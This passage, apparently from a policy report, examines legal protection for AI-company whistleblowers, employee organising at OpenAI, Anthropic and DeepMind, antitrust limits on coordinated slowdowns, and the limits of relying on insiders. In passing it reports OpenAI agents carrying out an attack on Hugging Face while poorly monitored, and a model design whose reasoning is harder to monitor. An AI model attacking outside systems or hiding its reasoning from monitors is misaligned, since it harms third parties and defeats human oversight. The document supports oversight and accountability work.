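People still at OpenAI may become more cautious whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In a published letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members, the three researchers asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and to say clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

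Anthropic gave its staff a rule of this kind the same month, telling them to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as the designs of its models. An Anthropic researcher in Balesni's position would at least know not to discuss model designs, although that was the subject Balesni was most worried about.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI could have ignored them, because Democrats were then in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues,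 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so from January their committees could demand the investigation's findings.

#### Earlier cases

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning (Silicon UK, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Unlike the three researchers in 2026, he says OpenAI told him exactly which action it dismissed him for, so outsiders can judge whether it was serious enough to justify dismissal.

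Ryan Beiermeister's case at OpenAI raises the same problem, though it involved no leak. She lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product, and the company cites an unrelated allegation that she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and argues that her colleagues will draw their own conclusions from that.

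### Why a warning about AI often has no legal protection

American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, but most protect only people who report violations of law. They work fairly well for an accountant who finds false invoices but badly for an AI researcher, because few laws specify how thoroughly a company must test a model or how confident it must be that people can control it.

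Suppose a researcher believes that her company skipped a pre-release test of whether a model could break into computer networks without help. No rule required the test, and her manager tells her that the launch can't wait. She then takes her concern to a government agency, and the company dismisses her. She has not reported a crime, and she can't show that the model has harmed anyone.

Her contract creates another problem. OpenAI no longer makes most former employees choose between their shares and their right to criticise it, a choice that put nearly $2 million of Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at risk. But AI companies can still require staff to keep technical information confidential, which may well include a description of an unreleased model's tests. A federal trade-secrets law protects someone who gives a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of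 law. Our researcher doesn't suspect a violation, so that law may not protect her either.

Finance has better models. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. AIWI wants Congress to adopt a similar ban for AI. Without one, an employee might win a retaliation case and still face a claim that she broke her contract.

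### What each law would do for her

The table compares the main laws, and one bill, on the questions that matter most to an employee.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | Managers with authority, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Court orders and legal fees |
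| New York's labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Law-breaking, or a substantial and specific public danger | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| Illinois' Whistleblower Act | Employees | Law-breaking, or a substantial and specific public danger | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and applicants | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Set by each member state |
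| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly staff of listed companies | Securities or shareholder fraud | Supervisors, federal agencies or Congress | Reinstatement and back pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Law-breaking, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The company or the government | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

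#### California

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, was written for cases like this, but its section on retaliation covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Our researcher probably qualifies if she runs safety tests, but a colleague who trains the model and notices the missing test probably doesn't. Jacob Coxon worked on training, so he might not have qualified if he had taken his concerns to the state instead of resigning.

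She would also need good reason to believe that the danger was catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues explain means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A skipped test makes this harder, because she would have learned from its result how dangerous the model was. Her case would be stronger if the previous model had come close to failing the same test.

SB 53 gives her another ground for reporting if her company had promised to run the test. The law makes large developers publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it. Skipping a test that the framework requires could therefore be a violation that she may report, whatever the likely damage. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise fewer tests. California's general whistleblower law covers all kinds of staff, but it too requires a suspected violation.

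SB 53 might give some help to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, if their jobs fit its definition of who is covered. Internal warnings about models that people can't monitor could count as protected reports if the danger was grave enough. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt probably would not, because the law protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company. If a researcher could show that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

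#### New York and Illinois

New York's general labour law would suit our researcher better, because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues describe it as the exception among the states. Illinois's Whistleblower Act has had similar wording since 2025. Neither law requires the employee to work on safety, so an engineer who trains models could use them.

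She would still have to describe a danger. "We skipped a test" may be too vague, but "the last model could break into hospital systems, and nobody has checked whether this one is worse" sounds specific enough. New York also normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, which our researcher has done. The main drawback is that many frontier researchers work in California.

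California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress may override them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a package by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years, or longer if Congress renewed it. Staff can report violations of any duty in a safety law, so removing a duty weakens their position even if the law on retaliation stays the same. The original draft of the package included its own whistleblower protections, so whether employees would gain or lose overall depends on which version Congress passes.

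#### The European Union

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. So in Europe our researcher might have a violation to report even though no rule named the test her company skipped. She could argue that without that test the company had not evaluated the model properly.

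The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when an employee has reported a breach to the authorities and they haven't acted in time. None of the American laws in the table clearly does this. The directive's protection works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco could send a report to EU authorities in Brussels but could not count on a European court to reinstate her.

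#### Companies with listed shares

Anthropic's employees gained a possible new protection when the company listed its shares in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect staff of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. For example, if a company told investors that it ran a particular test before every release, the Act might protect an employee who reported that this was false. Her legal claim would rest on the harm to shareholders, even if she was mainly worried about harm to the public.

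#### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. bill, would be the most useful of these to our researcher if it became law. The bill defines an "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, so she would not need to name a law that the company had broken. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a model, and it doesn't limit protection to safety staff. Sayidali and colleagues add that where "substantial and specific" appears elsewhere in federal law, courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

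An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. She could get her job back, twice her lost wages and compensation for damages, and her contract could not make her give up these rights or force her into private arbitration (Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). For well-paid researchers, compensation for damages could matter most. Someone on a base salary of $350,000 who was out of work for a year would get $700,000 in doubled wages. If she had also lost 50,000 unvested Anthropic options, they would have been worth about $4 million at the prices of the November listing.

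AIWI sees other gaps in the bill. Even with reasonable evidence of retaliation, she would have to win her case before a court could order the company to take her back. By then, the model she had warned about might be obsolete. The bill protects reports inside the company and to outside authorities, but not warnings to the public, even when the other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. An employee who posted her concerns on social media, as Coxon did, would therefore be taking a risk unless she had already resigned.

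Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

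The bill has broad support but has moved slowly. Obernolte co-sponsors the House version, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help, but the current sponsors have had more trouble getting a vote than finding allies.

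### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17 per cent of detections, more than either auditors or the SEC, whose jobs were much closer to detecting fraud. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

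The second figure is alarming, but it comes from at most 37 cases (17 per cent of 216), and some of those employees were never named. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and problems that managers quietly fixed after an internal complaint. Employees whose complaints are handled well have no reason to go public, so the typical complaint probably ends better than these did.

It is unclear how well the 17 per cent figure applies to AI. Frontier companies are more secretive about their models than most companies are about their accounts, and the models have not had the decades of auditing that accounts have. Outsiders may therefore depend more on employees. But fraud has a legal definition and leaves false numbers as evidence, whereas honest researchers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

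Money also seems to matter. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no such reward. The existing reward scheme might cover an AI company that lied about its testing to win a Pentagon contract, but our researcher would get nothing for reporting that a company had skipped a test it never promised to run.

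### Reporting inside the company, and where to get advice

OpenAI's revised policy lets staff report safety concerns anonymously even when nobody has broken a rule, so it covers our researcher better than most American law does. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should therefore have such a channel, even though none of them had published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026.

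A channel for raising concerns doesn't guarantee that managers will act. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cited The New York Times. The warnings didn't prevent the attack, but they later gave the lawmakers something specific to ask about. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in August when it replied to an earlier letter.

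Internal complaints can also expose the person who makes them. Astral Codex Ten warns that if an employee complains to managers and the same concern later reaches the press, the company can easily guess the source. Companies also check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone struggling to decide whether to leak it tends to read it more than most people do. So a whistleblower who tells her employer first, as New York expects, may lose her anonymity, though the expectation is sensible if the employer is honest.

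Psst, a non-profit, gives confidential legal advice to technology workers thinking about whistleblowing or resigning. Its lawyers may suggest options that an employee had not considered, and Psst can arrange help with the press for those who leave.

Psst asks people to contact it over Signal, from a personal device with no employer software on it. This helps against ordinary workplace monitoring, but OpenAI asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. An employee can refuse, but she might lose her job. If our researcher wants advice, she should probably get it before she tells her manager about the missing test, while she can still decide whether to put her name on the complaint.

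## Unions and agreements between employees of rival companies

An AI researcher who refuses to build something she thinks is dangerous risks her job, and her manager can usually give the work to somebody else. If enough colleagues refuse with her, the company may have to drop the project, but a rival can then build it instead. Some employees hope to solve both problems by organising inside their companies and then making agreements with employees of rival companies. American law protects employees fairly well when they act together over their own jobs, but much less when they object to what AI might do to everybody else.

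These efforts are at an early stage. Nobody appears to have gone on strike at a frontier company over the dangers of its models. Google DeepMind's London staff are the closest to official union recognition, but they were still waiting to vote at the start of December 2026.

### Scott Alexander's proposal

In November 2026, Scott Alexander proposed a plan in Astral Codex Ten that begins with at least two employees forming a group. They don't need to win an election or even call themselves a union, and Alexander suggests the name "OpenAI Research Council" for people who find the word "union" too hostile. A union that won a secret ballot of the staff could force the company to bargain in good faith, but not to agree to anything. Alexander doesn't expect AI employees to take that route, which he says would also restrict their freedom to campaign on matters unrelated to work.

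The group would then look for demands that concern both safety and working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or more staff for safety teams. Alexander thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would be a popular first issue because it threatens researchers' jobs. Colleagues who don't worry about extinction might join for that reason. The group could also set a deadline for the company to admit outside evaluators, or ask how it divides its computing power.

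The most ambitious step is for groups at rival companies to make matching promises. Suppose Sam Altman tells OpenAI's staff that they must build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build one first. The OpenAI group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If so, both groups could refuse to work on the design, and neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. Alexander imagines that, in an extreme case, two groups could negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force it on their employers, giving governments a starting point for an international agreement.

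He thinks a group could be useful even where employees trust their leaders. A company's safety promises are hard to believe when nobody inside can enforce them. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a company whose staff had threatened to protest if it broke its word.

Alexander doesn't discuss how the two groups would check on each other. Anthropic's staff can promise to strike over a looped transformer without revealing whether the company is building one. But if OpenAI's staff later want to check that Anthropic's staff are keeping their promise, somebody at Anthropic has to tell them about an unreleased model, and people can be fired for that. An outside evaluator with access to both companies might be able to check instead, if the companies allowed it.

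### What American labour law protects

Alexander is right that employees can act together without a recognised union. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on organising, protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and HR NEWS notes that this protection covers non-union workers too. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven workers without a union who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

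The law is less clear about which subjects count. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected employees who wanted to hand out a newsletter that discussed the minimum wage, so the law can cover political campaigning that affects people as workers. But the Court added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, denied protection to nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, reasoning that they had acted for their patients and not over their own working conditions. A researcher who strikes to protect the public would be in a similar position.

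Alexander considers whether human extinction would count as a bad working condition and concludes that it probably wouldn't, because it would be just as bad for everyone else.

The table applies these rulings to some likely demands. The last column is only an estimate. Staff whom Google dismissed over the Project Nimbus protests complained to the Board in 2024. A ruling in their case might have partly clarified how the earlier rulings apply to such demands, but no outcome has become public, according to HR NEWS.

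| Demand | Connection with employees' own jobs | Would the law protect a strike over it? |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation for raising safety concerns | Direct | Probably |
| Limits on automating researchers' work | Direct | Probably |
| More people on the safety team | Partial, through workload | Perhaps |
| Outside evaluators by a fixed date | Weak, unless staff can take complaints to them | Doubtful |
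| No model design that hides its reasoning | Weak | Probably not |
| No military contracts | Weak | Probably not |

The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees on the company's behalf. Directing AI agents presumably doesn't make someone a supervisor. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court excluded managers as well, because they form and carry out the company's policies. Many team leaders at AI companies probably fall into one of these groups. If Samuel Marks of Anthropic is right that more senior employees are more concerned, the Act excludes many of the most concerned employees.

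Refusing a single task can be riskier than a full strike. When employees refuse part of their job but do the rest for full pay, the Board generally treats this as a partial strike, which the law doesn't protect. In Alexander's main example, researchers refuse to build one kind of model. If they kept working on everything else, OpenAI could probably dismiss them even if their refusal had a good connection to working conditions.

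Even when a strike over pay or conditions is lawful, *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) lets the company hire permanent replacements. Strikers who offer to return normally have a right to the next suitable vacancy, so Alexander's claim that the company can then fire them because it has filled their jobs is slightly too pessimistic. But a vacancy a year later would come too late for someone who wanted to influence this year's model.

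Employees who strike over something unrelated to work usually commit no crime, but they lose their protection against dismissal. Alexander thinks this matters little, because good researchers are so scarce that no company would want to fire dozens of them, and trying to would be a public-relations disaster. His argument is fairly convincing for a group of that size, but it is much weaker for the first two people who put up a sign, who need legal protection the most.

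### Antitrust law and deals that executives favour

Altman has said he would slow down alongside rivals. One reason the companies haven't agreed to do so is that Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble, according to two unnamed people in a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Individuals who break this law can go to prison, and people harmed by the agreement can sue for three times their losses.

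A concern for safety would not necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Two AI companies could more easily defend a shared safety test than a promise to hold back better models, especially because many worried employees believe roughly what the Court rejected.

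Labour groups are exempt from antitrust law, because otherwise almost any strike could look like a conspiracy to restrict output. The classic statement of the exemption is *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), in which leaders of a carpenters' union faced criminal charges over a strike and boycott against the brewer Anheuser-Busch. The Supreme Court held that the union was exempt as long as it acted in its own interest and did not "combine with non-labor groups", which include employers.

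Under later rulings, a union can lose the exemption by acting together with businesses. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), electrical workers in New York had joined local manufacturers and contractors in a scheme that shut out equipment made elsewhere. The Court held that a union could not help businesses do what the law forbade them to do themselves. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court said that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with one set of employers to impose wage terms on others.

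So the exemption depends heavily on who arranged the refusal. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic decide on their own to refuse a design, and each company gives in separately, the researchers have a reasonable case for it. They would still have to show that they were acting in their interest as employees, which is easier to show if the design threatens their jobs than if it threatens humanity.

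If Altman privately encouraged his staff to make the demand and asked them to get a matching promise from Anthropic's employees, the employees would look like messengers between two competitors. If Dario Amodei gave the same encouragement, a prosecutor could argue that the companies had made the agreement themselves and used their staff to disguise it. Alexander acknowledges that the legality could depend on how much the arrangement seemed like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two men.

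The more executives help, the less the exemption covers, which undermines one of the plan's main attractions. Alexander presents unions as a way for well-meaning executives to slow down when they otherwise couldn't. Those executives also can't safely create a friendly staff council, because the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to control or finance a group that deals with them over working conditions. An executive who wants a slowdown would do better to ask Congress for permission to coordinate.

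Alexander is willing to accept some legal risk because he expects artificial general intelligence to arrive before court cases are resolved, and thinks any penalties would probably be weak. That may be true for employees with good lawyers and plenty of money. A company might worry more about the legal risk while the president is hostile to a slowdown.

### How a conditional pledge reduces the risk

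People who agree about a danger may still fail to act, as a simple model shows. Suppose a researcher and her colleagues each decide whether to refuse a project. If they all refuse, she gains *b*. If she refuses alone, she loses *c*. If she complies, she gets 0. When *p* is the chance that the others refuse, refusing is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* to her on average, so it is better than complying when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

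With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an employee should refuse if she thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the others will. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. A researcher who has already sold her shares may be close to the first case. A colleague with millions of dollars still to vest may be close to the second, and could comply despite being just as worried about AI.

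A conditional pledge lets employees find out whether enough colleagues would refuse before anyone takes a risk. Each signs a promise to refuse if, say, at least 100 colleagues sign by a certain date. If only 60 sign, the pledge lapses, everyone carries on working, and the payoff is 0. If enough sign, they all refuse together and the payoff is *b*. An employee therefore no longer has to be 25 or 75 per cent sure of any colleague before she signs.

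This works only if the company doesn't see an incomplete list, so the signatories need a lawyer or another trusted person to keep it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a failed pledge leaks and she suffers the full cost of having refused alone. In the harder case, where *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, her expected cost when the pledge fails drops from 3 to 0.3. She should then sign if she thinks the pledge has more than about a 23 per cent chance of success, down from 75 per cent.

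Some signatories will also back out. If only 70 per cent keep their promise, the organisers need 143 signatures to get 100 refusals. They could raise the threshold to allow for this, but a higher threshold would be harder to reach.

Another problem is free-riding. In the model, a researcher who complies gets nothing. In practice, if her colleagues stop a dangerous project, she is safer whether or not she joined them, so she might prefer to let them take the risk. A pledge reduces this temptation when she thinks her signature could be the one that reaches the threshold, but does little when she thinks the organisers will reach it without her.

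Groups at rival companies could make the same kind of pledge, with each promising to refuse only if the other does. That would remove the fear of acting alone. It could also make each refusal achieve more, since a refusal at OpenAI has more effect if Anthropic isn't building the same thing. But if the planned refusal would be legally unprotected or break antitrust rules, making it conditional doesn't change that.

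### What employees have organised so far

Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Irish Times, it started as an experimental project to create "stronger safeguards" and help employees collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Alexander says the coalition already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise. Neither account gives its size or names its funders. Secrecy protects the members, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the coalition could organise a walkout or still consists mostly of a few committed people.

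The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, is an older example of organising without a majority. In November 2026 it petitioned against Google's plan to block schools from its search engine if they turn off its Gemini AI tools. Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026) reported that hundreds of workers backed the demand and that the union represents more than 1,000 people. Google's leaders acknowledged the petition but did not answer its specific demands. The union has survived for five years, but its members are a small fraction of Alphabet's workforce of well over 100,000.

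#### The union drive at DeepMind

Employees at Google DeepMind in London have gone further towards a conventional union. In early May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Military uses of Google's AI were the main cause. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands:

- End the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military.
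- Restore the promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.
- Create an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Let individuals refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

Only CWU members at DeepMind voted on unionising, although many headlines reported that staff had voted 98 per cent in favour. The union's statements don't say how many members it had there. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise at that stage.

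On 19 May, DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the two sides had 20 working days for the talks and could agree to extend them. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise a union.

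By 1 December a ballot on union recognition was approaching, though *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gave no date. About 1,200 people work in the office, and the union will win if more of them vote yes than no. The organisers hope that more than half will vote. If 600 people voted, 301 yes votes, or about a quarter of the office, would be enough for recognition but a weak basis for a strike.

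Winning also might not give them what they want. DeepMind described the original request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the subjects Britain's statutory procedure covers. Steinhorn reports that management now argues staff cannot negotiate over which contracts they work on. The company could agree to discuss more, but the law would not require it to.

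The right to refuse a project is probably the most promising of the four demands, because it concerns an employee's own duties. It could also work like a strike. If most of the people who understand a system refused to work on it at once, Google would have to manage without them. Google would presumably notice this and ask for limits on the right.

The employees have discussed stronger action. One told The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that if management ignored the union, they would consider a "research strike" or stop improving Gemini. In a research strike, employees would avoid work likely to improve Google's main products significantly. The idea is appealing for people who worry about the pace of AI, because it would slow new models while leaving existing services running. But British law protects strikes only in disputes mainly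 about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work, so a strike to end a military contract might not be protected.

#### Sofia Liguori's regret

Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October over military contracts, had helped with the union drive. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori had come to think of her work on electricity grids as "building the nice face of the devil". She stayed for another year to organise, and in February she helped arrange a demonstration outside the office. By the time she left, she thought petitions weren't enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted by HR NEWS.

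She told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand strikes because their models need continuous maintenance, but said she was not claiming that a strike was close. Her own stoppage in April shows the difficulty, because one person's absence did nothing to stop the Pentagon contract.

Her resignation may have won a more modest change, to DeepMind's employment contract. She published the contract's terms, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn says that DeepMind is now looking to change existing contracts because of her campaign, and Breese describes this as a U-turn. If so, she won a concession on free speech by resigning publicly, while several petitions on military work had won nothing comparable, though the free speech concession was also much easier for Google to make.

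### Why organising may fail

Well-paid people may decide that a strike isn't worth it. A Meta employee trying to organise colleagues in London told Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, that until recently most had accepted the risk of layoffs in return for high pay. In the United States, union membership is 3.7 per cent in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with about 10 per cent across other industries, according to official statistics that Steinhorn cites. Frontier researchers earn far more than most people in that category, and many could also lose unvested shares.

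Kate Andrias, a labour-law scholar, is more hopeful. In Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, she argues that tech workers often choose their careers because they believe technology helps society, and feel betrayed when an employer uses it in ways that don't. The Meta employee's colleagues seem to have changed their minds after the company began recording their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. More than 1,600 signed a petition against the recording. But they were objecting to how Meta treated them, so this is only weak evidence that they would strike over a danger to other people.

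Employees who organise may also disagree about their goals. Liguori said in Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026) that talk of AI agents "going rogue" distracts from the choices people make about how to use them, but Coxon resigned largely because he feared that humans would lose control of AI. At DeepMind, Liguori found broad support for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but much less agreement about military work in general, because many colleagues think the West must defend itself against Russia and China.

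People with such different concerns could probably agree on a right to refuse work and on protection for critics. They would find it harder to agree on whether to strike over a new training run or a defence contract. A group that takes up every grievance may lose members who joined over only one, and a group that focuses only on extinction risk may stay small.

Companies outside the agreement are the most serious problem for anyone trying to slow AI down. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design that OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff had refused to build. If an outside company finished it three months later than OpenAI or Anthropic would have, the refusal would have delayed it by about three months. That might be enough time to find a safer design or persuade a government to act, but the employees would have to make the same sacrifice again for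 the next such design.

In much of Western Europe, workers can bargain with a whole industry at once, so an agreement across rivals would be much less unusual there. American workers mostly bargain company by company, and most of the frontier companies are American. Organising is also slow compared with AI progress. DeepMind's staff asked for union recognition in May and had not voted nearly seven months later. Alexander thinks AI could begin making researchers obsolete in 2027.

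## The risks of relying on insiders

Regulators, evaluators, campaigners and the public learn much of what they know about unreleased AI models from the people who work on them. Those people may not know about a danger, may be wrong about it, or may have reasons to play it down. A company can also respond to a leak by telling outsiders less. Formal oversight solves some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone volunteering information, but inspectors still need staff to tell them where to look.

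### What insiders may not know

An employee can object only to what she knows about. Suppose each person who knows of an alarming test result has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person will report it is about 96 per cent if 30 people know, but only 27 per cent if three do. A company can therefore make a warning much less likely, without threatening anybody, by keeping the work within a small group.

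OpenAI seems to have been fairly open internally. According to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, it stored most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their job. Some staff complained for years that this made spying easy. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps much of the most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve an open research culture, partly because researchers like it.

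Outsiders shouldn't assume that most employees are uninformed, though more of them may be in future. OpenAI has a good reason to restrict what its employees can see. In October 2026, US agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But restrictions meant to prevent spying also keep information from employees who might have objected to what they saw.

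Employees also know little about what goes on at rival companies. Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, yet he told The Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Hindustan Times, that METR's published investigation of OpenAI's agents had shocked him. He resigned days later. METR's outside investigation helped prompt his warning.

Outsiders can partly make up for these gaps by choosing which employees to question. An evaluator could ask for a list of restricted projects and interview whoever ran the tests on each one. A regulator who waits for employees to come forward may hear nothing, which is poor evidence that a model is safe.

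### Shares, friendships and faith in the company

An employee with unvested shares may lose money if her warning damages the company. She probably also likes her colleagues, some of whom may have made the decisions she would be criticising. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI's employees had decided how to test the models that attacked Hugging Face, whether to supervise them, and how soon to resume after a partial fix. Any of those employees who reported a failure might have been reporting their friends or themselves.

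Sincere belief can be a bigger obstacle to warnings than money. David Robinson, who left OpenAI that autumn, said the company's "unimpeded optimism" made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). An employee who shares that optimism has no concerns to report, so neither legal protection nor a reward would prompt her to give a warning.

Many people at Anthropic believe their company is the careful one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, partly supports them. Anthropic again got the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, while xAI was among three companies that failed. But a company can be more careful than xAI and still not be careful enough, so employees who mostly compare their employer with its rivals could badly misjudge the danger.

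Insiders' policy proposals may also suit their employer, even if everyone is honest. Anthropic's draft federal bill is the obvious warning, although it was written by the company and its worried staff may have disliked it. A legislator who took advice only from people at Anthropic would probably hear a lot about the risks of a hostile president and less about rules that would cost Anthropic money.

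Advisers should therefore disclose their shares, and legislators should give extra weight to advice that would hurt the adviser's own company. Disclosure won't correct for friendship or misplaced faith, so legislators also need a second opinion from someone at a rival company, and preferably a third from someone who has never worked in the industry.

### How worried staff can make a company look safer

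At the end of May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned, OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee. Six of its nine members were employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). They included John Schulman, the head of alignment science, and Aleksander Madry, who ran the team that tested for catastrophic risks.

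Altman was also a member, though the others were serious people whose names could reasonably have reassured an outsider. Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) noted that the other five employees had all backed him during the November 2023 revolt. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expected none of the other members to have "anywhere close to an equal voice". Within months, Schulman left for Anthropic and OpenAI moved Madry to other work.

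Employees can also reassure the public without meaning to. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. Another participant worried that listeners instead hear cheerful talk about technical progress and conclude that the scientists have things under control.

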